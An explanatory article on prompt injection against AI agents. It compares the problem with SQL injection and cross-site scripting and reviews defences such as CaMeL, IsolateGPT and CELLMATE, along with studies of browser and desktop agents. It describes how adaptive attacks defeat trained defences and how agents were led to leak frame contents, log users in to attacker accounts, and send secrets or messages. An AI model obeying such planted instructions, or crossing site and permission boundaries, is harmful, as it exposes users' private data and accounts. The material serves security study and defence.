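Attacks on AI agents often begin with prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text that it should only read. Web developers have dealt with this kind of mistake for more than 25 years in SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Both have fixes that work, though developers were slow to adopt them. Prompt injection looks very similar, but nobody has found an equivalent fix.

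### SQL injection

Many websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a library's website has a search box for authors. When a reader types "Woolf", the site's code pastes the name between quotation marks in a command to find every book whose author is 'Woolf'. SQL uses the apostrophe as its quotation mark, so a reader who searches for O'Brien ends the quotation after the O. The database treats the rest of the name as part of the command and returns an error because it isn't valid SQL. An attacker could instead follow the apostrophe with valid SQL that makes the database reveal or delete records.

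*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, by the hacker rain.forest.puppy, gave an early public description of SQL injection in the online magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998. The fix is a prepared statement. The site's code sends the database a command with a gap for the author's name, and sends the name separately. The database has already determined the command's structure, so it treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as just another character. The popular database MySQL introduced prepared statements in a test release in June 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the American government agencies CISA and the FBI. Some other databases already had them.

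Prepared statements became the default gradually. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C puts the peak of SQL injection attacks at around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and David C writes that websites now rarely have the flaw.

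Other software has been slower to change. CISA and the FBI issued their alert after attackers used SQL injection against a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. Twenty years after MySQL's release, the agencies were still urging manufacturers to make prepared statements the default. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues flaws, moved SQL injection from third to second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). This doesn't necessarily contradict David C, because MITRE draws on flaws reported in all kinds of software, including products that few people use.

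### Cross-site scripting

Web pages mix text with tags, which are instructions to the browser. If a visitor to a message board puts bold tags around a word in a comment, and the site pastes the comment into its page unchanged, other visitors see that word in bold. Their browsers treat the visitor's tags as instructions from the site. Other tags make the browser run a script, a small program. An attacker could post a comment containing a script that reads what other visitors see on the page and sends it elsewhere.

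Microsoft engineers began researching the problem in December 1999 and chose the name "cross-site scripting" on 17 January 2000, according to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009). The CERT Coordination Center, which handled internet security incidents, published an advisory on 2 February. CERT had no reports of malicious use, though it noted that discussion sites had long guarded against scripts in messages. The next day, Shockro forwarded the advisory to the Bugtraq security mailing list and commented, "there's nothing seriously harmful about this, am I right?" (*Fwd*, 2000).

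CERT's advisory already included the main fix, which developers call output escaping. Before the site puts a comment on a page, it replaces the characters that have a special meaning with codes that the browser displays but does not act on. At first developers had to remember to do this everywhere a page displayed outside text, and one omission could let an attacker in. Two popular toolkits for building websites later made escaping automatic, Django in 2008 and Ruby on Rails in 2010.

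Content Security Policy adds a second layer of protection. The site sends the browser a list of allowed script sources, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. A site can also use it to block scripts inserted into the page itself, which limits the damage if a developer forgets to escape a comment. Firefox supported an early version in 2011. Browsers apply this protection only if the site sends a policy.

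Cross-site scripting is still a problem. Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) reports that the company dealt with more than 970 cases in its own services between January 2024 and mid-2025. These were vulnerabilities that attackers may not have exploited. In the year to July 2025, Microsoft paid researchers $912,300 for reporting such flaws and rated only two of that year's 265 cases critical. The company has had escaping tools and Content Security Policy for years, but it runs a great deal of code and researchers keep finding places where those protections fail.

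For both web flaws, most of the delay in fixing them came after a good repair existed. Prompt injection does not yet have a good repair for developers to adopt.

### Where the likeness ends

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model does. As with the library's search box, the developer combined instructions with a stranger's text and expected the software to keep them apart.

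A database can keep instructions and data apart because it has fixed rules about which parts of a command are instructions and which are values. Prepared statements use that distinction. A language model has no such rules. It receives its input as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates which token is likely to come next given all the tokens so far. Labels and training can change how much weight a web page gets, but nothing in the calculation stops the page from influencing the next tool call. The page must have some influence, or the agent could not use what it reads.

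David C therefore thinks it is dangerous for security teams to treat prompt injection as another form of SQL injection, since they may expect a similar fix. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on the attacker's behalf. Alice's email assistant is a confused deputy when it forwards her messages to a stranger. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by changing its code, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion less likely and limit its consequences. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

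One simple rule in the article is that while a model is processing information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. The rule comes from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, Alice's assistant could not open her private files or write to her colleagues while reading a stranger's email. That would stop the theft described earlier, but it would also prevent a lot of useful work. For example, to answer a stranger who wants to arrange a meeting, the assistant has to look at Alice's calendar.

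David C's argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future model that could separate instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research question. Researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition of the separation, and they don't know whether a model that provably maintained it would be capable or affordable enough to use. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate the two.

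### Instructions that an agent has to follow

To be useful, an agent has to follow some of the instructions in the material it reads. For example, it has to follow a tool's documentation, which the user didn't write, to use the tool correctly. Christodorescu and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a user asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab. The agent sees on the page that this issue depends on another one, so it summarises both. Text from the page has changed the task, as it does in a prompt injection, but here the change helps the user. Telling the two apart requires knowing where the text came from and how much it changed what the agent was doing.

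They compare this with dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches more code while running. Web pages do this constantly, for instance to show another company's map or advertisement. Browsers limit the risk without judging whether a script is malicious. Content Security Policy controls which scripts load, and Subresource Integrity can confirm that a script has not changed since the site's developer approved it. The same-origin policy and sandboxes limit what the outside code can reach.

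Agents lack the information needed for these checks. A script usually comes from an explicit web address, which the browser can compare with a list. It is much harder for an agent to tell where an instruction came from, since a page on a reputable site may include strangers' comments and an email may quote someone else's document. Website owners also choose which outside scripts to include, whereas Alice doesn't choose the documents her assistant will come across, and she expects it to work out details she left unsaid.

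The browser can also give an outside script less power than the page around it. An agent has no dependable way to limit the power of one paragraph of its prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points to control-flow integrity, which restricts what code an ordinary program may run next. No comparable policy exists for deciding whether an agent should follow an instruction it has just found.

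### Training models to ignore planted instructions

AI developers have tried to train models to separate instructions from data. One method, the instruction hierarchy, trains a model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's rules outrank the user's request and both outrank text from a tool. StruQ puts the request and the data in separate fields and trains a model on examples in which the data field contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign shows a model two answers to the same poisoned input and trains it to prefer the one that completes the user's task over the one that obeys the attacker.

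Defences like these often do very well in their developers' own tests. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection in this way, let through only 2% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with planted instructions. But those attacks were fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who knows that a target uses SecAlign can keep changing the text until an attack works.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In their automated attacks, a program proposed text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the most promising attempts to write the next ones. One version repeatedly rewrote its best candidates, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third used the target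 model's internal calculations. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

Ten of the 12 defences dealt with prompt injection. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the prompt to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text | Over 95% |
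| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in the data field | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to screen text | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to screen text | 71% |
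| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The other two defences were against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to make the model misbehave. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against both. Human participants together succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

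Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. Some presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required, such as deleting a file to comply with an office policy on rescheduling meetings. Repeating the user's request does little against this, because the model treats the harmful action as part of that request. These texts are also hard for a detector to filter out, since real offices send similar messages and blocking them all would make the agent useless.

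The study shows that a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of security, but its percentages do not show how often criminals succeed against real products. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power. When attacking detectors, they also used a confidence score after each attempt, which a criminal might not be able to see. They did not try to measure how much work each defence adds for an attacker. The tests also differed between defences. The StruQ test, for instance, only required the model to print a chosen phrase, which is easier than getting an agent to steal a file. The researchers still think detectors are worth having, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks.

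Newer models may well resist better than those in the study, which is more than a year old. Work on image recognition gives some reason to expect this. Training image models on a fixed set of manipulated images failed, but they became meaningfully more robust when developers generated new attacks against them throughout training. OpenAI applied a similar idea when it used an automated attacker to train its Atlas browser agent. However, the image models became robust only against the kinds of manipulation used in training, and an attacker writing in ordinary language can vary an attack in far more ways.

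Combining defences has not solved the problem either. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most work on defences concerned injection, yet no strategy did well on robustness, coverage, cost and scale together. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and described current defences as "weakly compositional", meaning that using two together doesn't reliably combine their protection.

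### What a 1% failure rate means

How much the remaining 1% matters in the 99% monitor that Christodorescu and colleagues describe depends on the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

This comes to about 63% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300. The table also covers a monitor that fails a tenth as often.

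| Chance of getting through per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

An attacker could make 300 attempts by sending 300 emails to Alice or one email to each of 300 people. If the monitor were ten times better, the attacker would need about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. That helps against an attacker who has to craft each attempt by hand, but sending 3,000 emails costs a spammer very little.

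Real attempts are rarely independent. A monitor that refuses an email once will probably refuse an identical copy, so sending 100 copies helps the attacker less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do much better than the formula predicts. Meta SecAlign's failure rate, for example, was 2% on fixed attacks and 96% under adaptive search. Buyers therefore can't learn much from a published attack success rate unless they also know how many attempts were allowed and whether the attacker could adapt between them.

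Limiting the number of attempts helps. David C recommends logging failed tool calls and responding to them, since attackers will probably need to refine their text before it works. If a system locked an attacker out after five refusals, the attacker's chance of success in the example would be about 5%. But an attacker who can buy the same agent can practise on their own copy, where nobody else sees the failures, and send Alice only the version that worked.

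### CaMeL

The designers of CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, assumed that a model reading hostile text will sometimes obey it. They limited what the attacker gains when that happens. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works before proposing an extension. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to find Bob's email address in her team's message channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

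1. A planning model receives Alice's request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program reads the messages, asks a second model to find Bob's address in them, and sends the note to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, starts running the program. It fetches the messages and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
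3. The interpreter passes the messages to the second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value of the kind the program asked for, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address along with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends the note, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the arguments and those records, and allows or refuses the call.

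Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel telling the assistant to delete Alice's files. The message might fool the second model completely, but that model can't delete anything, and the program has no step that deletes files. This is close to how a prepared statement works, because the structure of the task is fixed before any untrusted text arrives.

The stranger can still try to change a value. If the stranger's message gets the second model to return the stranger's address as Bob's, the program will call the intended tool with the wrong recipient. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also records where each value came from. A policy could refuse any recipient whose address came from the channel, but Bob's real address came from there too, so the policy would also block the note Alice wanted to send. The developer could instead have Alice confirm the address,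 or have the program take Bob's address from her address book.

Some attacks need no forbidden tool call. If Alice asks for a summary of the channel, a planted message can make the second model leave something out or get it wrong. CaMeL will deliver the false summary as planned, and Alice may act on it.

This security makes the agent somewhat less useful. In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, modestly fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended agent. The loss could be larger for people who want an agent to decide what to do as it goes. Like the policy writer in Conseca, the planning model cannot handle a request to do whatever an email asks when it has not read that email.

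Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES, a related design, also need tools whose purpose is clear from the call. This makes both designs a poor fit for agents that work through clicks and keystrokes.

Another weakness of CaMeL is that it may find a problem only after most of the work is done, because it checks each tool call when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a company that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval request, CaMeL detects this only at the last step, after a possibly long and expensive investigation. CaMeL also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as a requirement that the agent eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket.

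Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of which steps can follow which, and a program called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had warned that features of Python make plans hard to analyse in advance. CaMeLoT can analyse them partly because CaMeL's restricted version of Python leaves out some of those features, such as loops with no clear limit. CaMeLoT also treats each remaining loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules that depend on an actual value, such as whether a particular person may read a particular file, can be checked only once the plan is running.

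## Isolation: the browser's same-origin policy and agents that cross it

CaMeL limits the damage from a deceived model by fixing the steps of a task in advance, while isolation keeps the model away from data and accounts the task doesn't need. Web browsers have isolated websites from one another since the 1990s, so an unfamiliar website in one tab can't read the email open in another. An agent built into the browser may be able to read both. A hostile page that deceives the agent can then reach data the browser would never have given the page.

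### What the same-origin policy forbids

Suppose Alice is logged in to her bank in one tab and opens a recipe page controlled by an attacker in another. The attacker's script runs in the same browser that holds her account balance and her bank cookie, the data that keeps her logged in. The same-origin policy stops the script from reading or changing the bank's page and from reading the cookie. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port number, such as https, bank.com and 443. If any of the three differs between the script's page and the page it tries to read, the browser blocks the access.

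The rule also applies within a single page. Many pages contain frames that display other pages, such as advertisements or maps. If the recipe page displays the bank's page in a frame, Alice sees both, but neither page can read the other without the other's explicit permission.

The policy mainly restricts what a page can read from other sites. The page can still load pictures and scripts from those sites and send requests to them. The policy doesn't restrict Alice, who can copy her account number from one tab and paste it into another. Browser designers left that decision to the user. An agent that reads pages and types into them takes the user's place and can carry information between sites just as freely.

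### From one process to a process per site

The University of Washington dates the same-origin policy to 1995. Browsers enforced it through checks scattered across their code, and the details varied between browsers. *Site Isolation* (Oskov and Reis, 2019), a talk about Chrome's design, describes the browser of the late 1990s as a single process, meaning one program with one area of memory. Every open site shared that memory, so an attacker who found a bug in the code that displayed pages could get past the checks and often into the rest of the computer.

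In the late 2000s, browsers began to split this work between processes. A trusted process kept control of the computer's files and network, while restricted processes displayed the pages, often with one process per tab. This made it harder for a web page to install malware. Engineers had to make the display code run as several copies at once, but they could keep most of its basic assumptions. The bank's page and the attacker's page could still share a process, for example when one displayed the other in a frame.

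Chrome's next step, Site Isolation, gave each website its own process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that this step took far more work, with an implementation of almost 450,000 lines of code. The most disruptive part was moving a frame into a different process from the page around it. Features such as searching for a word on a page had relied on direct access to every frame, so engineers had to rebuild them to work across processes without leaking the frames' contents. The change increased Chrome's memory use by 9–13% and page load time by less than 2.25%.

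The engineers also compromised by having Chrome separate sites rather than origins, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com can share a process. Up to 13.4% of page loads involved a page that changed its own origin while running, and a stricter boundary would have broken many of them.

The Chrome team had planned Site Isolation as protection against bugs in the display code. In early 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. Spectre could let a script read other data in its process even if the browser had no bugs. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) announced in July that the feature was on by default for desktop users. The Android version came later and covered only sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Mozilla began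 the equivalent project for Firefox in April 2018, and three years later The Hacker News (2021) reported that Mozilla was rolling the feature out.

It therefore took 23 years for a major browser to enforce the same-origin policy with a process boundary by default. Throughout that time, the policy still gave users basic protection, though browsers enforced it imperfectly. Some browser agents have removed that protection.

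### Seven browsers with agents

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built harmless web pages that each named different animals liked by a person called Alice. One page mentioned cats and contained a frame from another site that mentioned horses. If an agent looking at the outer page answered that Alice likes horses, it had read across the boundary between the two sites.

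The researchers asked three groups of questions about each product. The first covered what the agent could read, including frames, other tabs, hidden text and off-screen parts of the page. The second covered what users had typed and whether the agent would type, follow instructions on a page or run its own code there. The third covered whether information from one site stayed in the agent's chat and reappeared on another site. When an agent failed or refused, the researchers repeated the test at least three more times in new chats.

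The table gives the results most relevant to isolation. Atlas has two rows because its Agent Mode, which can operate websites, behaved very differently from its ordinary assistant.

| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Reads a password field | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | No | With permission |
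| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, when using the user's logins | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

A "yes" means the agent did it at least once, but a "no" is weaker evidence because an agent's training may make it refuse something it can do. The ordinary Atlas assistant, for instance, sometimes included a frame's contents in early trials but not in the final tests.

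An agent that reads a frame becomes dangerous when it can also send what it has read to someone else. Reading the frame is not harmful in itself, and a user who asks for a summary of a page may want everything on it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the danger on Atlas in Agent Mode. A user asked for a summary of a page, and text on that page led the agent to include the contents of a frame from another site and type the summary into a form, which sent it to the page's owner. They also demonstrated the reverse attack, in which the frame takes information from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying because sensitive sites usually block other sites from embedding them but often display third-party advertisements.

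Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, because they could read frames from other sites and act on pages. They refused the researchers' simple planted instructions, so the researchers did not show a working theft on any of them. On Claude for Chrome, the researchers got a framed page to change the text of the page around it, but only after the user confirmed the action. Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts on any site, which would make a successful injection more damaging there.

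The Atlas result is also limited, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner used a simplified injection on their own test pages. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection. The test shows that Atlas had no barrier of its own between the two sites once the agent obeyed the injected instructions. The researchers did not try to determine how often a criminal could make it obey.

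Their main conclusion is that in these four products, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. In an ordinary browser, no text on the recipe page, however persuasive, affects the barrier around the bank page. Once an agent can cross that barrier, the bank page's security depends on the kind of model training that adaptive attackers usually got past.

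Firefox avoided the problem by limiting what its assistant could see and do. When the user clicked a button to summarise a page, Firefox sent the model the text of the outer page and left out the frames. An injection therefore couldn't make the model reveal what was in a frame, and the model had no way to act on the page. These limits also made Firefox's assistant one of the least useful of the seven.

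These products change quickly. The table describes them as of early 2026, and any vendor may have closed a gap or opened a new one since. Google introduced Auto Browse during the tests, and before that Gemini could not type into pages. In April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner updated their advice to users, warning most strongly against Claude for Chrome and rating Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini as riskier than Brave, Edge and Firefox. The researchers published their test pages and prompts, so a buyer can run the same checks on a current version. Gifts from Microsoft helped pay for the study. Microsoft's browser, Edge, was among the more restricted products in the tests, but it was also the only one that read tabs from other sites without asking.

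### Old web attacks in a new form

The security company Trail of Bits reached a similar diagnosis in January 2026 by attacking several browser agents, which it did not name because the vendors had declined to coordinate disclosure. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the setting into four trust zones: the agent's chat, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. It then sorts the harmful flows between these zones into four kinds:

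- Outside text enters the chat, where the model may obey it.
- Private data from a website enters the chat, and usually goes on to the model company's servers.
- Something in the chat changes the user's state on a website, for example by logging them in.
- Data from the chat leaves in a request to the outside.

Even one of these flows can do harm by itself. Using only planted text, the testers got an agent to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Combining flows can do more harm. In one test, planted text made the agent silently log the user in to an account the attacker owned, where the user might then enter private information. In another, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalised results and sent it to the attacker. Lists of approved websites did not reliably stop leaks, because the address an agent requests can itself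 carry data.

Trail of Bits compares the planted text to cross-site scripting, and thefts from logged-in accounts to cross-site request forgery. In a request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as the user's bank. The browser attaches the user's cookie, so the bank treats the request as genuine. Browser agents also send the user's cookies when they fetch pages. The comparison understates the new risk because an agent can read the reply and pass it on, whereas the same-origin policy normally stops a hostile page in an ordinary browser from reading it.

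A quick fix is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser with none of the user's cookies or history. The agent then has no access to the user's accounts, so it can't expose them, but it also can't do anything in them unless the user logs in again. For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's chat. The chat would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered it. If the list were empty, the agent could make requests to any origin. If it held one origin, the agent could make requests only to that origin. If it held two or more, the agent could make no requests, since nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

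This rule is simple enough for ordinary code to enforce, and it would have stopped many of the thefts, but it would also block much of what people want from a browser agent. If Alice asked for the cheaper of two hotels on different websites, the agent could open the first hotel's page but wouldn't be allowed to open the second. The original same-origin policy didn't cause this problem because Alice compared the sites herself.

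### Agents with access to a whole computer

Some agents run outside the browser and rely on the operating system for isolation. OpenClaw, an open-source agent first released in November 2025, can read files, run commands and send messages on its user's computer. In 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tested OpenClaw and three similar agents: IronClaw, which is designed with security as the priority; Nanobot, which has a small codebase; and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

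The researchers tried 16 attacks, using either a malicious skill (a third-party package that extends the agent) or messages from someone already connected to the agent. They restored each computer to a clean state before every attempt. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the attack had its intended effect, so the result didn't depend on what the agent reported. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. The table shows how many succeeded, leaving out attacks on features that an agent did not have.

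| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which code the agent's tools run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox protecting the computer and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
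| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. Nanobot's sandbox blocked all five attacks of the relevant kind, but it is off by default and the researchers had to turn it on. The sandboxes in IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one attack through because of small mistakes. An attacker could change IronClaw's configuration, and NemoClaw revealed its standing instructions.

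Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user persuaded the agent to reveal a secret another user had given it. In the other, the agent sent a message to someone who had never contacted it. Operating systems have long prevented leaks like the first by giving each process its own memory and each user their own files. An agent could similarly keep a separate session and workspace for each user. It could also run each tool in a fresh context with only the data needed for that step, so one tool's output couldn't influence the next. None of the four agents did this deliberately.

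Other known techniques need less adaptation. A filter on outgoing traffic can limit which sites and people an agent contacts, provided it covers every channel. Logs that programs can add to but not erase would have preserved evidence of an attack. Several of these protections already existed among the four agents, so combining them would help without new research. The exception is data execution prevention, which marks areas of memory as data so that the processor refuses to run them as code. Language models have no equivalent, for the same reasons that prompt injection is so hard to fix.

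The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. The researchers repeated them with other models and concluded that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks. That holds for IronClaw, where six attacks still worked with GPT-5.5. The OpenClaw results support it less well, because the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five. But the researchers did not rewrite the failed OpenClaw attacks to suit the new model, so five is probably too low. A better model seems to help most when the software around it offers little protection, and the user then has to rely on the model to refuse the attacks.

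### A separate model for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applied process isolation to assistants that use third-party apps. In most assistants, the descriptions and outputs of every app share one context, so any app can influence what the model does with the others. IsolateGPT gives each app its own model instance and memory. A trusted hub receives the user's request, chooses the apps and, with the user's consent, passes messages between them in a fixed format.

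In one test, a user asked for the cheaper of two taxi rides. The first taxi app contained an instruction to add $10 to its rival's fare. The ordinary assistant followed it, but in IsolateGPT the instruction could affect only the app it came from, and a separate, empty model compared the fares. Isolation also protected against accidental leaks. After a user had booked a doctor's appointment, the ordinary assistant passed details of their heart surgery to a flight-booking app that had asked vaguely for personal information. IsolateGPT needed the user's permission to share the data.

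Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against both systems, using GPT-4. About 20% succeeded against the ordinary assistant. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning, and could succeed only if the user agreed. The study did not cover how people respond to such requests, so the success rate could be anywhere from zero to 7.6%.

Isolation made the assistant slower but no worse at its benchmark tasks. The extra time was under 30% for about three-quarters of requests. Requests that needed several apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30, because each app's model had to do its own planning. In a sample of requests, the cost of running the models rose by 85%, though this increase is easier to accept now that models are much cheaper.

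Isolating apps from each other helps less when one app has everything an attacker needs. An email app, for example, reads strangers' messages, holds private ones and can send new ones. IsolateGPT asks the user before an irreversible action such as sending an email, so here the defence again depends on the user's answer.

### Limiting an agent to the sites a task needs

Google's approach for Chrome limits an agent to the origins relevant to its task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, two lists that the browser keeps while the agent works. The agent may read from origins on the first list, and may read and act on origins on the second. If Alice asks the agent to add a recipe's ingredients to her supermarket basket, the recipe site belongs on the first list and the supermarket on the second. Her bank is on neither, so an instruction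 planted in a recipe comment can't make the agent open it. The browser also withholds frames from unlisted origins, so unrelated advertisements in those frames never reach the model.

A gating function decides which origins are relevant without seeing any untrusted web content. When the agent wants to visit a new page, this check uses a variant of a second Gemini model that reviews the agent's actions. Ordinary code also allows the model to write only known public web addresses, since an invented address could carry private data.

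The design keeps the agent more useful than the rule Trail of Bits proposed would, because information can still move between sites on the lists. But that means the recipe comment could still influence what goes into Alice's basket. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google has not explained how the browser determines relevance or how well that judgement resists manipulation. Parker wrote in December 2025 that Google had initially implemented only the list of sites where the agent may act. This may be why Gemini could still read frames from other sites when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it about two months later.

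### Checking web requests instead of clicks

A list of allowed sites doesn't control what an agent does on them. An agent with access to Alice's supermarket account can fill her basket, but it can also change her delivery address. A monitor that sees only clicks can't easily tell these actions apart. Blocking particular browser commands also doesn't work well. When Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, barred an agent from going directly to a website, the agent reached the site through a search engine.

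The system checks the requests that the browser sends to a website's server. Actions that affect the user's account generally end in such a request, and its address and contents usually show what it does. Each website would publish an "agent sitemap", a list that matches requests to actions such as viewing a basket or placing an order. The website or another trusted party would also write policies, such as one that allows an order only up to a chosen amount.

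Suppose Alice asks the agent to buy what is in her basket if it costs less than $50. A language model, which has seen her request but no web pages, selects the policies for viewing the basket and placing an order, and sets the limit at $50. Alice confirms the selection, which stays fixed while the agent works. When the agent clicks the order button, CELLMATE intercepts the resulting request, compares the total on the page with the limit, and allows or blocks it. The policy also needs a counter, because otherwise the agent could place two $49 orders without exceeding the limit on either.

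Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE's blocking on GitLab. Because planted instructions often failed against the available models, they wrote 12 scripts that behaved like an agent already under an attacker's control, with goals such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. CELLMATE blocked all 12. It made loading a series of pages take 7–15% longer, which is a small delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. This is good evidence that the enforcement works when a policy forbids the action, though the test covered only one website and two user tasks.

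Choosing the policy was less reliable. Three leading models selected the right set of policies for at least 94% of tasks. When a shopping task also needed a value such as a spending limit, they got both the policies and the value right in 81–97% of cases. One model confused a wish list with a shopping basket. Alice is supposed to catch such errors when she confirms.

Like Conseca, CELLMATE can't evaluate what an agent writes when the policy allows the action, so the agent could still leak private information in a permitted GitLab comment. The prototype also doesn't check WebSockets, the continuous connections some websites use to send updates.

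The largest obstacle is that websites have to take part. The researchers wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 project functions, and a site would have to update its sitemap whenever its functions changed. If a sitemap omits an action, the user has no more protection for that action than before. Meng and colleagues doubt that websites will soon build special interfaces for agents, noting that most sites took about two decades to adopt TLS, the encryption behind https. Sitemaps need less work than new interfaces, but they could face the same delay because websites would have to do the work of protecting their users from another company's agent.

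## Permissions: from Android prompts to agent approvals

IsolateGPT and CELLMATE both leave some decisions to the user, who must approve a message between apps or confirm a policy. Android has also relied on users' approval since 2008. Research soon showed that most users paid little attention to what they were agreeing to, but Google did not change the basic design until 2015. Agents now use similar prompts and can produce far more of them.

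### How Android stopped asking for everything at once

When Google launched Android, developers chose the permissions their apps needed, such as reading contacts or using the camera, from a fixed list. Just before installing an app, users saw all the permissions it requested. They had to accept every one or do without the app.

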